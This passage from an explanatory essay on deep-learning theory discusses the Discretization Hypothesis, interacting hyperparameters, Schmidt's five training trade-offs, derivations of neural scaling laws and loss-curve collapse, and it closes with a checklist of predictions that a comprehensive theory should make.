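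| Useful | Reduces tuning, guides the choice of data, supports AI safety work | The theorem on Adam's β₂ requires values far from those in use |
| Humble | States where it stops applying | The noise explanation of Adam's advantage failed for full batches |

### Real networks as approximations to infinite ones

Many theorists believe, often without stating it, that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the "Discretization Hypothesis". The learning rate is the simplest example. On the loss ½w², gradient flow takes w from 1 to 0.368 in one unit of time. Two steps of gradient descent with η = 0.5 give 0.25, ten steps with η = 0.1 give 0.349, and 100 steps with η = 0.01 give 0.366. Smaller steps reduce the error but take more compute. According to the hypothesis, width and depth work the same way.

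The hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. At the edge of stability, a large learning rate can speed up training by keeping it in flatter regions, which looks like such a benefit. Central flows reproduce this effect with a penalty on curvature, so the hypothesis could still hold, but the penalty depends on η, so the theory still includes the learning rate. Theorists would need to say in advance which penalties they allow. Otherwise they could add a new one for every benefit of finite size, and no experiment could refute the hypothesis.

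A theory of large training runs also needs a limit in which model size and data go to infinity together. If the dataset stays fixed, an infinitely large model can fit it perfectly, and the gradual improvement with model size disappears.

Five of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list concern optimisation. One is testing the hypothesis. They also ask whether theory can eliminate all hyperparameters, whether it can predict how fast the loss falls with scale, why curvature rises and how it affects what a network learns, and what makes an optimiser good. They expect a theory of learning mechanics to solve these problems within a decade. They word the last question as why Adam and Muon "consistently outperform" SGD on large language models, which needs rewording because SGD can match Adam when batches are small enough.

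### Objections to the programme

One objection is that language models are too complex for a theory built from first principles. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small pieces can be useful long before anyone explains the whole. Their examples include scaling laws, µP and theoretically motivated optimisers, such as Shampoo and Muon. µP is a good example, but the others are weaker, since scaling laws are fitted curves and most of the theory of Muon came after its success.

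Some smaller results are also missing. Telgarsky, in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, asks when gradient descent learns useful features, and so needs less data than a linear approximation of the same network. One proof covers a two-layer network whose target is the product of two inputs, but it fails with standard initialisation or with a product of three inputs. The question remains open for practical Transformers. Telgarsky suggests a conditional theory, in which researchers assume that gradient descent efficiently finds a simple solution with low loss and work out what follows, much as computer scientists rely on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

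A second objection is that the explanation lies in the data, which may be too irregular for a simple theory. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory has to cover both the data and the learning process, and that natural data has regularities such as Zipf's law. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion below it support the first part of this answer. The reviewer cites a 2016 result that networks trained with SGD can easily fit random labels, which teach them nothing about new examples. An explanation of why networks generalise must therefore refer to the data or the task, but it must also refer to the network, because other learners fail on the same data. The answer is convincing, though it makes a theory harder to build, since nobody has a theory of natural data either.

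The third objection is that engineers do not need a theory. The reviewer writes that learning mechanics has mostly explained already known phenomena. µP is the exception, but the reviewer adds that even its rules can be found by experiment or from toy models. Deep-learning engineers told the reviewer that the theories had not helped them with language models. This criticism is largely fair, although researchers had Adam's stability threshold three years before they connected it to loss spikes.

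A related worry is that AI systems will understand deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues expect experts to remain involved, though that forecast could be wrong, and argue that human oversight of AI needs a theory that people can follow. Even if an AI system found the theory, it would have to pass the same tests as any other, so a complete account would still have to contain the same things.

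### Why separate theories do not add up

Gan and colleagues describe current analyses of language models as scattered and isolated within sub-topics. Combining them would not produce a complete theory, because each part of the training recipe changes the effect of the others.

A comprehensive theory would have to cover interactions between design choices. In the June 2026 study of Adam and SGD, the combined effect of three design changes to ResNet50 was about 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects, so even a perfect theory of each change alone would have left about 60% of the combined effect unexplained. Training settings also interact. The learning rate changes the curvature that limits how large it can be, the best β₂ depends on the batch size, and the best schedule can differ between Muon and AdamW. The nine rows in SmolLM3's table of settings give 36 pairs that could interact, before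 counting the architecture or the data.

Using an example from physics, Simon and colleagues argue that researchers can understand hyperparameters without solving the full equations of training. Whether a fluid flows smoothly through a pipe depends on the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, but only through one combination, the Reynolds number. Doubling the diameter and halving the speed leaves this number unchanged.

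A comprehensive theory would have to show whether a few combinations of quantities determine how a run turns out. The earlier sections contain several candidates. One is the learning rate times the sharpness, which full-batch gradient descent brings to about 2. Another is ηλT, which measures the length of a run of T steps in units of AdamW's averaging timescale. A third is the ratio of the batch size to the critical batch size.

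### Five trade-offs

In *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, Schmidt asks why work on deep networks so often means "fixing one thing and breaking another". He suggests that training has to balance five quantities.

| Quantity | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Signal flow: how signals and gradients change in size between layers | Gradients explode | Gradients vanish |
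| Input sensitivity: how much the output changes with the input | The model overfits | Different inputs become indistinguishable |
| Parameter sensitivity: how sharply the loss curves as the weights change | Only tiny steps are safe | Only huge steps make progress |
| Landscape: how complicated the loss surface is | Too many spikes | Too little flexibility |
| Feature plasticity: how much the internal features change | Training becomes chaotic | Features hardly change |

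Changing a network's activation function, the nonlinear function applied inside it, can solve one training problem and create another. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), keeps every output between 0 and 1, which limits input sensitivity. But its slope is at most ¼, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink a gradient to less than a millionth of its size if the weights do not compensate. ReLU avoids this shrinkage for positive inputs, where its slope is 1. But its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a weight can change the gradient abruptly. In Schmidt's terms, ReLU improves signal flow but worsens parameter sensitivity. GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, reduces that sensitivity.

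Normalisation and residual connections form a similar pair. Normalisation lowers both kinds of sensitivity, sometimes too far, and residual connections raise them again.

Schmidt presents the list as an attempt, and it does not yet predict anything. It gives no safe range for any of the five quantities and no way to calculate how much changing the activation function would move each one. The useful next step towards a theory would be to measure all five in the same runs while changing one part of the recipe at a time, and to look for rules that predict how all five change.

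### Scaling laws as facts to derive

A comprehensive theory should also explain the most regular measurements in the field. Neural scaling laws describe how the final loss falls as models and datasets grow. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, a common form is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + C/Dᶜ,

where E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and researchers fit A, C, a and c to experiments. The exponents determine the returns to scale. If c is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the last term.

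The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Minimising the loss with ND fixed gives

a·A/Nᵃ = c·C/Dᶜ.

The two shrinking terms therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows. If a = c, the number of weights and the number of tokens should both grow as the square root of compute.

Engineers use these laws to plan large runs, but nobody has derived the exponents for such runs. Simon and colleagues list several possible sources, including the structure of the data, the architecture and the optimiser.

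### A model with a power law

In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) solve a simplified model in which the optimiser can change the exponent. The jth entry of each input has typical size j^(−p), and the target is a sum of the entries with coefficients j^(−q). The model receives only d random mixtures of the entries and learns one weight per mixture, using SGD on fresh examples.

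Leaving out the random mixing and the gradient noise shows where the power law comes from. The curvature for entry j is j^(−2p), so gradient descent needs about j^(2p) steps to learn it. After r steps, it has learned roughly the first r^(1/(2p)) entries. The loss comes from all the others, and adding up their contributions gives

loss ∝ r^(−(2p + 2q − 1)/(2p)).

For p = 1 and q = ¼, the loss falls as r^(−0.75), because many small components remain to be learned at every stage. A model with d weights cannot reach a loss below order d^(−1.5). The two limits are of the same order when r = d², which takes compute proportional to d³, so the best achievable loss falls as compute^(−0.5).

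Gradient noise can change this exponent, and a theory of scaling based only on the data would miss the difference. For p = 1 and q = 1.5, the noise makes part of the loss fall as r^(−1.5) instead of r^(−2), and the random mixing adds a term of order 1/(d√r). At the best model size, the loss then falls as compute^(−0.75). Without the noise term, it would fall as compute^(−0.80). A million times more compute reduces the loss by a factor of about 32,000 with the noise term and about 63,000 without it.

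The model has fixed features, squared error and plain SGD, and its data follows power laws by assumption. With a day of computing on one A100, Paquette and colleagues reached model sizes at which the measured exponents were still changing, so a straight line fitted to a few small models can give the wrong exponent for large ones.

### Loss curves that coincide

Scaling laws usually describe the loss at the end of a run, but the whole loss curve can be regular too. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained Transformers with 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and on small images turned into tokens. They gave each model the amount of data that made the best use of compute. They then subtracted the estimate of E from the loss, divided the result by its final value, and measured time as a fraction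 of the run. The curves for all model sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another.

The scaling formula explains this for a constant learning rate. Let x be the fraction of the run completed. At the end of a compute-optimal run, the data term is a/c times as large as the size term, whatever the size of the model. The rescaled loss is therefore

((a/c)·x^(−c) + 1) / (a/c + 1),

which does not contain N. The table shows its values for a = c = 0.3.

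| Fraction of the run | Excess loss relative to the end |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.49 |
| 10% | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.12 |
| 100% | 1 |

A model trained for too long has a different curve. If its data term is only half its size term at the end, the value at 10% of the run is 1.33 instead of 1.50. Engineers could use such differences to detect bad scaling. When Qiu and colleagues replaced µP with a single learning rate for all widths of a feedforward network, the curves separated even for small models whose final losses were almost identical.

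When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves matched more closely than curves from repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds. This is possible because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of the noise that a given point shares with the end of the run. As the learning rate falls, less new noise enters between the two.

A calculation on a quadratic loss also predicts how the schedule changes the curve. Gradient noise adds about ¼ηV to the loss, where η is the current learning rate and V is the total variance of the gradient after the optimiser's rescaling. Qiu and colleagues replaced ¼ with a fitted constant, 0.21, and the same value worked across schedules, model sizes and run lengths. The prediction still needs a reference run at a constant learning rate and measurements of V. The explanation of the collapse also assumes the power laws, so it doesn't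 explain their exponents.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made the first quantitative prediction of such an exponent for language models trained on real text. Their theory covers runs in which only the amount of data limits the loss, and it uses two properties of the text:

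1. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−γ).
2. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).

A dataset of P tokens measures correlations with a random error of order 1/√P. The model can only use a correlation that exceeds this error, so it can look back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Substituting this distance into the first property gives

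excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, γ is 0.325. If β were 1, the exponent would be 0.16, and ten times as much data would cut the excess loss by 31%. Doubling the usable context would take four times as much data.

The predicted slopes agreed well with the measured ones for small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on both TinyStories and Wikipedia articles. The researchers fitted no constants to the scaling curves, but they could not count every possible context in the text. They instead estimated γ from the losses of a trained model, so the prediction still requires one good training run.

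The formula contains neither the architecture nor the optimiser. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the network quickly learns everything within the distance it can use, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. A fuller theory would have to derive which networks and training recipes learn fast enough. It would also need exponents for model size and compute. Two months later, Simon and colleagues counted the result as progress but concluded that no framework yet predicts exponents reliably across realistic settings.

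### A checklist

A comprehensive theory should make the following predictions before a training run starts. The last column gives the extra information that the closest current methods need.

| Prediction | Test | What current methods still need |
|---|---|---|
| The best learning rate | It matches the final loss of a full sweep | A sweep on a smaller model |
| The onset of instability | It gives the step at which training reaches the edge of stability and the learning rate at which it diverges | Curvature measurements during the run |
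| The shortest sufficient warmup | A shorter warmup raises the final loss and a longer one does not lower it | A tuned threshold or an estimate of the lowest possible loss |
| The better optimiser | It ranks SGD, Adam and Muon on a new network and dataset, and gives the batch size at which the order changes | Trial runs with each optimiser |
| The loss curve under a new schedule | The error is no larger than the difference between random seeds | One or more reference runs |
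| The scaling exponents | They match fits for model size, data and compute | A trained model, and then only for data |
| The joint effect of several changes | It is correct even when the effects do not add up | Runs with every combination |
| The theory's own limits | Predictions hold inside the stated limits and fail outside them | Experience from failed runs |

When a prediction is made matters as much as how accurate it is, because researchers can usually find a formula that fits results they have already seen. They should therefore publish each prediction before the runs begin and let another group choose the network and the data. Any constants fitted to one family of models should stay fixed for the next. Most of these tests could start with models of 10 to 100 million weights, which are small enough to train hundreds of times.
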